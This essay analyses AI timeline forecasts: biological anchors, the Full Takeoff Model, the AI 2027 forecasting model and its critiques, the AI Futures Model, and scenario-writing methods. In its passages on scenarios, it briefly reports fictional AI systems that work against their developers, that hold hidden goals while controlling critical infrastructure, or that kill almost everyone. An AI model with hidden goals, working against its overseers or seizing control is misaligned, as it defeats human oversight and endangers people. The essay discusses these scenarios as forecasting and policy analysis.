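In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs of these forecasting models against Epoch AI's measurements, and Astral Codex Ten used his work to explain why Cotra's dates now look too late. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

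Cotra's estimates were close on spending and hardware prices. About three quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms, which improved about 3x a year instead of the 1.3x she assumed. Her main source had found that the computation needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7x a year. She lowered this rate because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Most of the error on algorithms came from using the image recognition rate, and her adjustment added the rest. She had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

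Crox then put new inputs into the Full Takeoff Model. He started from a date of 2040 for full automation, a few years earlier than the dates in Davidson's report. The difference may come from letting AI systems think for longer to make up for smaller training runs. Davidson found that this brought his best guess forward by about five years.

Crox updated the growth rates, which alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. He also replaced the brain-based requirement with one based on what AI systems could already do. He guessed that AI systems in late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and used Davidson's estimates to work out how much further they had to go. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, which alone moved the date to 2032. Together, the two changes moved it to late 2028. Across his aggressive, central and conservative scenarios, the dates ranged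 from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to the corrected growth rates, but the lower compute requirement mattered at least as much, and it is still a guess. The main problem is that Crox relied on Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, and the evidence for that had not improved. The 2.5% starting point matters less, because starting from 1% would raise the requirement to about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which adds less than five months at 10.7x growth a year.

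METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) describes a forecasting model with only eight parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions. If computation keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. This is close to Davidson's date but only weakly confirms it, because the model uses much the same trends and predicts a narrower milestone.

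### Are brains relevant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected AI much sooner than Cotra did, rejected the whole method. He argued that the amount of computation a brain or evolution used is a poor guide to how much engineers will need, and that researchers might discover an approach too different to count as a more efficient version of the old one.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found, but still valued the method because it sets early and late limits on the plausible dates. That defence works better for the late limit. If as much computation as evolution used would be enough, the available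 computing power will eventually reach that amount, but nothing in the comparison rules out an approach that needs less. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's final distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

Yudkowsky argued that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, people would find a better one before then. So far no new approach has replaced training ever-larger neural networks. His conclusion that 2050 was too late looks right, but for a different reason from the one he emphasised.

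The dates hardly change if we drop the stranger anchors and keep only the brain-sized network that learns over hours or days, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out.

### Is the requirement just a guess?

An early reader of Cotra's spreadsheet replaced her values with his own and got a median of about 2030, compared with her 2050. With that much flexibility, forecasters could start with a date and choose parameters that produce it, especially the weights on the anchors, which no experiment can check. But readers could also see in the spreadsheet where the two forecasts differed, and researchers could measure one of the inputs, algorithmic progress. Five years later, they had measured it well enough to show that Cotra's value was much too low.

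In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because she had used a wide distribution for the computing requirement but single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in hardware prices. In the worked example, with a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, growth rates of 3.6x and 10.7x give dates almost eight years apart, so a forecast that uses only one of these rates leaves out that range of dates.

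### How long can computation keep growing?

Spending can't grow 2.5x a year for long. At that rate, a $1 billion training run becomes a $98 billion one after five years. Crox thought the trend could last until around 2030, when each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again to serve customers. He expected a training run in 2027 to draw between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts, which he considered feasible, but he saw serious obstacles to using 10 to 100 times as much computation. In his central scenario, he therefore assumed growth would slow modestly from 2025, while in the aggressive one he assumed hardware and algorithms would keep improving at their current rates.

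Data could also run short. AI systems need suitable text, tasks or practice environments to learn from, but the Full Takeoff Model and GATE both leave data out. Davidson thought that including it could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly companies can produce more. He pointed out that the supply of high-quality data, unlike computation, was not already doubling every one to three years. Partly because data takes work to gather, he expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than his simulations suggested.

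These limits matter much more if the requirement is high. In the worked example, suppose that effective compute grows 15x a year for three years and that spending then stops rising. Cheaper hardware (1.5x a year) and better algorithms (3x a year) would still increase effective compute by 4.5x a year. The wait for 10³¹ FLOP would grow from 3.7 years to 4.2, and the wait for 10³⁴ FLOP from 6.2 years to 8.8. The wait for 10³⁴ FLOP would be even longer if a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed the search for better algorithms.

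## Simulating the automation of AI research

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE rely largely on comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation full automation needs. METR's time horizons gave forecasters another starting point, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used in the model that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario.

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of the *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to run 30 copies per research engineer on 5% of its computing power, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. They estimated the arrival date in two ways and published the code.

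### Extending the time horizon

The simpler method starts in March 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and extends the trend until it reaches a threshold. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real projects that take about six months. Because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, he set the threshold on METR's scale at 10 working years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic set the threshold at 1.5 months.

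Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 45% to a superexponential trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to a slowing trend. The table shows how long the first two trends take.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

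With Lifland's threshold, the choice of curve changes the forecast date by three years. On the accelerating curve, the two thresholds give dates only eight months apart, although one threshold is 80 times the other.

These waits assume that research continues at its 2024 pace. The simulation shortens them as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland's central estimate was that AI already sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.1 and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5. The simulation also adds time for making the AI system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts a little because companies' internal systems are better than the ones they have released.

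### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on METR's RE-Bench problems, then adds time for each way that real work at an AI company is harder. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace, including those of professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
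|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests and only vague instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Many of these numbers are guesses based on other guesses. For the third gap, Lifland guessed how many months losing intermediate feedback would set an AI system back, how much of the gap that accounted for, and how much of the gap earlier progress would already have closed. He asked an AI system, o3-mini, to combine the three ranges. It returned 0.8 to 45 months, and he used that range because it seemed about right to him.

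Each Monte Carlo run adds up the sampled gaps and applies the research speed-ups. The samples are correlated, so a run with one large gap tends to have other large gaps too. The third gap can be at most six months shorter than its median but could easily be three years longer, so the median total tends to exceed the sum of the medians.

With this method, the median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 using Jurkovic's numbers, 2028 using Lifland's and 2032 using FutureSearch's. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains why FutureSearch's final forecast was a year later than that. For example, governments might intervene, and companies might have setbacks or prioritize other products.

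*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at listing what a job requires, so they discover new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. A reply there points out that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work. The last row of the table allows for overlooked gaps, but forecasters have the least evidence for that row, and FutureSearch's estimate for it is almost five times Jurkovic's.

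### What outsiders found in the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the equations and code. Part of the critique was about the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. When a Reddit user entered 15 nanoseconds in the public code, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

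*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December, argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This answers the objection about nanosecond starting horizons but doesn't show that 10% is the right number. Lifland had since estimated how hard doublings would be at different horizon lengths, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve, and they implied that the formula accelerated too early. He kept the formula because he found nothing better that was equally simple, and he still thought that superexponential growth had deserved a probability above 45%.

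titotal also ran the simulation backwards. For earlier years it gave research speeds below 1, as if AI assistance had once made research slower than having no AI at all. The cause was a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of the two speeds, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to average the *gains* over 1 and then add the 1 back, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The bug had brought the median forward by about nine months, and the forecasters admitted that running the simulation backwards before publication would have exposed it.

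For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to RE-Bench scores and projected saturation in 2026, but the simulation did not use that result. It used date ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The forecasters replied that they had published these ranges, but agreed that the explanation was unclear and that the RE-Bench step had little point. They later dropped that step.

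Another outside critic, Peter Johnson, prompted the largest correction. The original simulation assumed that permanently doubling the speed of research would make algorithms improve twice as fast permanently, even though ideas get harder to find. Fixing this moved the first method's median 13 months later. This correction and several smaller changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, and fixing the separate bug moved it to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500.

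The published description contained almost no equations, so readers needed the code to find these faults, and even the code was not always enough. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* describes how an outsider experimented with the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero, but missed most of what titotal later found.

titotal's broader objection was that METR's data could not support so many parameters. There were only 11 data points, and two curves with three parameters each fitted them about equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal therefore thought people should not base life decisions on the forecast. Lifland replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, since whether to go to law school depends partly on when AGI arrives, and that a factor missing from the equations is one he would have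 to adjust for by intuition. That is a good reason to write assumptions down as parameters. It doesn't make the resulting date more reliable than the assumptions, and here the most important one was the shape of the curve.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model with a website where visitors can change the parameters. It divides the automation of AI research into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, the second with the Superhuman AI Researcher, and the third with superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

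The same equations apply in all three stages. Software efficiency, S, is the algorithmic part of effective compute and grows at the rate

Ṡ / S = S^(−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

As in the Full Takeoff Model, an exponent (here β) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Experiment throughput is roughly how many experiments the company can run.

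The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, which limit overall progress because one kind of coding work can't easily replace another. Adding coders also has diminishing returns because they have to work in parallel. A hundred times as much coding labour speeds up the work only about tenfold.

Experiments need computing power as well as code. With both measured relative to today, throughput is

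X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is computing power for experiments, adjusted for its own diminishing returns, L is coding speed, and α sets their relative weights. The central estimate of ρ is −0.155. Because it is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can help. Suppose that the two have equal weights and that computing power stays fixed:

| Coding labour | Coding speed | Experiment throughput |
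|---|---|---|
| 100x | 10x | 2.9x |
| 10,000x | 100x | 6.7x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 87x |

Most of the benefit in the last row comes only with unrealistically large amounts of labour. The forecasters are also very unsure how much faster research would go with unlimited coders, with a 90% range from 2x to about 200x.

**Research taste.** The forecasters assumed that a researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. In the simulation, AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the people whose taste it surpasses. The simulation averages taste across the company. This average rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once AI's taste dominates the average. One reader objected that the best researchers set the direction for everyone else, so a simple average underrates them. A team member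 said the team had meant to use a different rule but ran out of time.

The second stage is short if coding automation speeds up experiments a lot, or if AI's taste is already good when the Automated Coder arrives and then improves quickly.

### Fast takeoff or fizzle

Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends largely on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose computing power is fixed and coding has stopped improving. With Lifland's median parameters from December, β is 0.315, and each doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by 2^0.248.

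For taste to double, software efficiency must rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.248), or about 16, which makes further progress 16^0.315, or 2.4, times as hard. Because research is only twice as productive, the next doubling of taste takes 2.4 / 2 = 1.2 times as long, and this slowdown is the fizzle. If the taste exponent (0.248) were larger than β (0.315), each doubling would be quicker than the last, which the forecasters call a *taste-only singularity*.

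The difference builds up quickly. If the first doubling takes six months, these are the total times in months:

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 5 doublings (32x) | 10 doublings (about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (typical of the AI 2027 forecasting model) | 17 | 19 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 60 |
| 1.2 (Lifland's median in December 2025) | 45 | 156 |

Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the first row. In the full simulation, companies also keep adding chips, so AI can reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity. The full simulation also limits how far taste can improve.

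A reader using the website noticed that making later horizon doublings harder lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, although horizons directly affect only the first stage. A member of the team then used a different parameter to delay the Automated Coder to about the same date, and the takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases. A later takeoff is probably slower because companies are adding chips more slowly by then. Kokotajlo doubts that later really means slower, because companies would also have accumulated far more computing power.

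The early versions left out the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better algorithms. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added that delay, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. They suspect they have missed other such steps.

### Why the forecast moved three to five years later

With Lifland's median parameters, the AI Futures Model gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder. The AI 2027 forecasting model had given January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with steady doubling, so the new date was 3.25 to 5 years later. The forecasters broke down the five-year difference:

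| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-ups from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| Including computing power for experiments | About 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Other parameter changes | About 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this, included in the last row, came from time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. The first row covers a less optimistic assumption about how much partly automated research helps, as well as diminishing returns and the interpolation bug, both of which the forecasters had already addressed separately.

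The forecast date moved later mostly because the forecasters changed their minds about how research works, not because AI progress had disappointed. The ranges should also be wide, because an error in the model moved the date by several years, and the Monte Carlo simulation varies only the model's parameters, not its equations.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The December version estimated the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder by extending METR's time horizons to a chosen threshold, but the choice of threshold was a matter of opinion. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software does only 10 years of software work, so an AI system with an 80% horizon of 10 years would already be superhuman. Others thought even three years was far more than an AI system would need.

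In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives, which they call anchors. They run the simulation with each anchor separately and combine the results, giving uplift the most weight.

The **uplift** anchor uses how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Going from 1.1x to 1.2x then counts as a doubling of the benefit. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028, which matches the date Lifland and colleagues show for this simple version.

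The present uplift is uncertain. METR's experiment found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4x on average. Starting from 1.2x, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 0.2 to 19, or 95-fold.

| Uplift now | Doublings to 20x | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
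| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The threshold matters less, since raising it to the full simulation's 32x adds less than four months to the 2x forecast. A doubling time of 3.6 months instead of five would shorten the wait to 15 months.

The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. In two surveys of Anthropic's staff seven months apart, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest AI system was above the long-term trend, and then to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

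A reader also questioned whether any speed-up shows that a company could do without its programmers. If AI did 95% of the coding work instantly and people still had to do the other 5%, the work would go 20 times as fast, but the company would still need those people. The forecasters avoid this problem in the full simulation by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. They consider permanent human-only tasks unrealistic, but we can't use the uplift trend to predict when the last of those tasks will disappear.

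**Revenue.** The forecasters relate the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its score on the capability index (ECI) and guess how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They expect annual growth to slow from Anthropic's tenfold to between fivefold and sevenfold. At those rates, guessing a revenue threshold ten times too low would make the forecast 14 to 17 months too early. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

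### Are the anchors independent?

All three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had chosen his parameters before calculating the results, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

I would give the agreement between the three runs only a little weight. They share projections of computing power and staff, and equations for turning research into progress, so an error in these would move every date in the same direction. Anthropic is the main source for both the uplift trend and the revenue trend. The same forecasters chose the current values and the thresholds, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift forecast before setting his uplift parameters.

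Comparing forecasters also suggests that agreement between methods depends heavily on who chooses the numbers. Kokotajlo's three methods agreed, but his final median for the Automated Coder was more than two years earlier than Lifland's. In a discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader pointed out that the two men's forecasts for a later milestone had not converged either, which Lifland called "somewhat concerning".

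### Measured and judged parameters

| Parameter | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizon and its doubling time | METR's measurements, plus a choice of period |
| ECI and its growth | Epoch AI's measurements |
| Coding uplift | Conflicting surveys and experiments, weighed by judgement |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | Judgement, informed by how fast AI passed through the human range on other skills |
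| Benefit of unlimited coders | Judgement |
| Horizon, uplift rate or revenue used to locate the Automated Coder | Partly measured now, but judged when extrapolated |
| How much easier each horizon doubling gets | Judgement |

With the horizon anchor, the Automated Coder's date depends most on the present doubling time, the threshold and how much easier each doubling gets. Of these, only the present doubling time is close to a measurement. In December, Kokotajlo's parameters gave 2029, but replacing his superexponential trend with a steady one moved the date to 2034. Keeping the steady trend but using the faster doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

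The length of the takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. In August 2026 Lifland raised the parameter for this rate from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests research taste. Readers could set the parameter themselves, but they could not check his reason for raising it because the results were unpublished.

The forecasters then adjust the simulation's output by judgement:

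| Forecast | Simulation's median | Adjusted median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, superhuman coder, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder, December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder, December 2025 | 2029 | 2030 |

Lifland moved his dates later mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the equations leave out. His 2025 adjustment proved sensible, since corrections to that forecasting model also moved its dates later. But he made the takeoff faster, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%. Kokotajlo intuitively expected the Automated Coder sooner than his simulation suggested, but he mostly deferred to the simulation and then added a year for caution. Outsiders can rerun the simulations but not these final adjustments, which rest on personal judgment.

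## How AI scenarios are written

The AI Futures Model gives dates for superintelligence, but its equations leave out spies, elections and treaties. Forecasters write scenarios to work out how people and governments might respond to AI and what their responses would change. Some scenarios predict what is most likely to happen, some lay out contrasting futures so that officials can test policies against them, and some describe what the writers think people should do.

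### A single predictive story

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its research, and China steals one of the systems. During 2027 OpenBrain's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. Researchers then find signs that the newest system is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months and people stay in control.

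Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and then asking what would come next. When they reached the end, they threw the story away and wrote it again. More than 100 people commented on it, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

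The team got its numbers for 2025 and 2026 mostly by extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They did much of the work on computing power early and put the results straight into the story. They could not use trends to predict what goals an AI system would have, so they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, to which Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20%. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the events to another year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The published simulation did not produce the story's date. The forecasts helped to set the gaps between milestones, but they served mainly to explain reasoning that was already in the story.

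Many claims in the story include numbers. In early 2026, for example, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help. In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from extra computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, overall progress is 1.25 times as fast (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5). By January 2027, algorithms improve 3 times as fast as without AI, which makes overall progress twice as fast.

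The team was much less confident in the scenario after 2026, because AI then starts to change the trends they had extrapolated. They thought the year-long progression from research engineer to superhuman AI could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then looked for a hopeful ending that began from the same situation. They tried to write one that still ended well if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but they could not find believable politics that would allow that much time. The published slowdown ending therefore depends partly on luck. They included it anyway to show which decisions mattered, and because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were.

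### War games

About 25 war games also informed the story. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, a game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project starts games there because it is the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, governments will consider extreme moves.

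Each player has a role with its own goals. A writer working alone can easily have a government do nothing while its rival pulls ahead, but someone playing that government will look for a response. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

The games show what could follow from the starting position, but how often an outcome occurs in them is a poor estimate of its probability. The organisers chose the starting position and the rules. The players, who have included AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists, had four hours to act as people with quite different jobs and information.

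### The year in the title

By the time the team published, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and Lifland had always expected slower progress. In the comments under Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critical blog post, Lifland said the story was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he gave about a 20% chance to AI progressing at least that fast. The team did agree that 2027 was the most likely single year, or close to it.

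Even well-informed readers mistook this modal year for a median. One early reviewer, who had played the war game and commented on the website before publication, called the story a "baseline or median scenario" in a post also titled *AI 2027*. The scenario's wording may have contributed, since one of its explanatory boxes describes AI's progress over 2027 as "roughly our median guess". The phrase refers to how fast AI would improve at that stage, but a reader could easily think it refers to the date.

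In November 2025, seven months after publication, the team added a note to the top of the page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and their medians were somewhat later. Lifland conceded that they should have made their uncertainty clearer from the start or taken the time to move the story to a later year.

### Contrasting futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its scenarios by combining factors instead of following one chain of events. Its researchers started with 25 factors that could affect important decisions and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. These include whether AI agents can make AI research as a whole at least three times as fast, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful AI systems. The researchers dropped public backlash because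 it would mainly act through other factors, such as the chance of a treaty, and job losses because they would mainly result from what AI can do.

They treated each of the nine factors as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. They then looked for pairs and triplets of outcomes to exclude. For example, they thought the United States and China would be unlikely to start an AI arms race if AI could not automate AI research. Excluding that pair removes a quarter of the combinations. They also excluded futures with powerful open-weight systems but no large-scale misuse, because they considered misuse more relevant to policy, though they did not think such futures unlikely. These two rules alone leave 288 combinations.

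The researchers grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives and wrote them year by year. Twenty outside experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry, gave feedback in writing and in online discussions between September 2024 and April 2025. The researchers changed the stories in response. For example, an arms race led to war in the first draft, but some experts suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, so the final version includes both endings.

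The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one developer dominates. The researchers also estimated how fast the largest training run would grow in each scenario. The last column below is calculated assuming that the yearly growth factor shrinks at the stated rate.

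| Scenario | Premise | Growth in first year | Each year's growth factor relative to the last | Total growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits | 2.5x | 0.7 | 5x |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | 3x | 0.8 | 14x |
| Diplomacy | A major incident slows development | 3.25x | 0.85 | 21x |
| Arms Race | The US and China back rival projects | 3.25x | 0.875 | 23x |
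| Takeoff | Automated research leads to superintelligence | 3.5x | 0.9 | 31x |

The growth rates come from the scenarios' stories, where events such as an invasion of Taiwan change the rates. The researchers therefore consider the differences between scenarios more informative than any single number.

Officials might use the set to test a plan to run public services on open-weight systems so that sensitive data stays in the country. In one ending of Plateau, open-weight systems keep AI cheap and widely available. In the other, hackers remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight system and use it to attack small companies and local governments. The plan works well in the first ending and badly in the second, but stronger cyber defences would help in both, so the government can fund them without knowing which ending is more likely.

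The similarities between Takeoff and AI 2027 are not independent confirmation, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were both in Takeoff's expert group and its researchers used AI 2027's computing projections to set upper limits on their own.

### Official scenarios and probabilities

Governments use similar methods. The UK's Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, starting with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

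Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set. It separates job losses from the adoption of AI, since companies could use AI widely without replacing many workers, and scores each of the resulting six uncertainties from 1 to 5. The new scenarios are:

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Less disruption than expected |
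| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Many developers compete, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | AI replaces many workers, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals control critical infrastructure |

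Even in the Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. All five scenarios leave out British government action so that officials can add a policy and consider what it would change.

The office doesn't assign probabilities to these scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning them to its own scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take every possibility seriously. The British scenarios also overlap, and the real future could move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. Experts wanted a varied set, so the fact that Take-Off is one of five scenarios doesn't mean it has a 20% chance.

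Officials still need probabilities for some decisions. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and prevents £10 billion of damage, but only in the Take-Off scenario. It is worth the money on average if Take-Off has more than a 10% chance, so someone has to estimate whether it does.

Some of the office's findings imply that certain outcomes are more likely than others. For example, it expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, which would make Open Frontier less likely than the scenarios in which they dominate.

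*Preparing for the age of AI*, from the German appliedAI Institute, does give probabilities. In August 2026 the institute put the chance of a plateau over the next 36 months at 5%. Its three projections differ only in how fast AI improves, which makes it easier to define them without overlap and therefore possible to assign them probabilities. But such projections include much less about jobs, security or international relations.

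### A recommended path

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a different kind of scenario because it recommends a plan. In AI 2040: Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The year 2040 is part of the recommendation, not a new forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan involves slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a "wish list".

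AI Futures Project wrote the plan as a story partly to find its weak points, a method it explains in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The writer tries to describe, step by step, a plausible future in which a proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story could do better by acting differently. The plan needs changing if it works only because a government or company ignores its own interests for no clear reason.

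The group found such a problem in its own plan for the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. When the writers reached that point in the story, they realised that neither country could check whether the other had stopped, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back several steps and added a crash programme to develop it. This also changed which policies they considered urgent in the real world.

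The same method can show that a policy doesn't address the main danger. One example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In AI 2027, OpenBrain comes to suspect its newest system of working against it. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but a Chinese rival two months behind may overtake it if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit would have little effect on that choice. The law might still have prevented some reckless product releases earlier, so this is only an argument against relying on the law alone.

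The group considers passing this test a minimum requirement for a plan rather than proof that it is good, like asking a construction company for blueprints before awarding a contract. A plan that works in the future it describes may still fail in another. One reader objected that Plan A assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. The same reader thought a government that accepted this view would probably take over the AI companies, a possibility missing from the plan. A commenter on the group's earlier post about the method warned against treating a country as a rational actor unless it has consistently behaved like one, and cited tariffs and export controls that seem to result from a leader's whims.

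The document also sketches several alternatives, from racing at full speed to an indefinite halt, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese website.

### What detail buys

Specific claims are easier to check and to disagree with. AI 2027 predicts that by July 2027 studios will be able to make a game of 2025 quality in a month, and Lunt publicly predicted that they won't. The AI Futures Project encouraged such responses by offering $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and $100 for finding an error.

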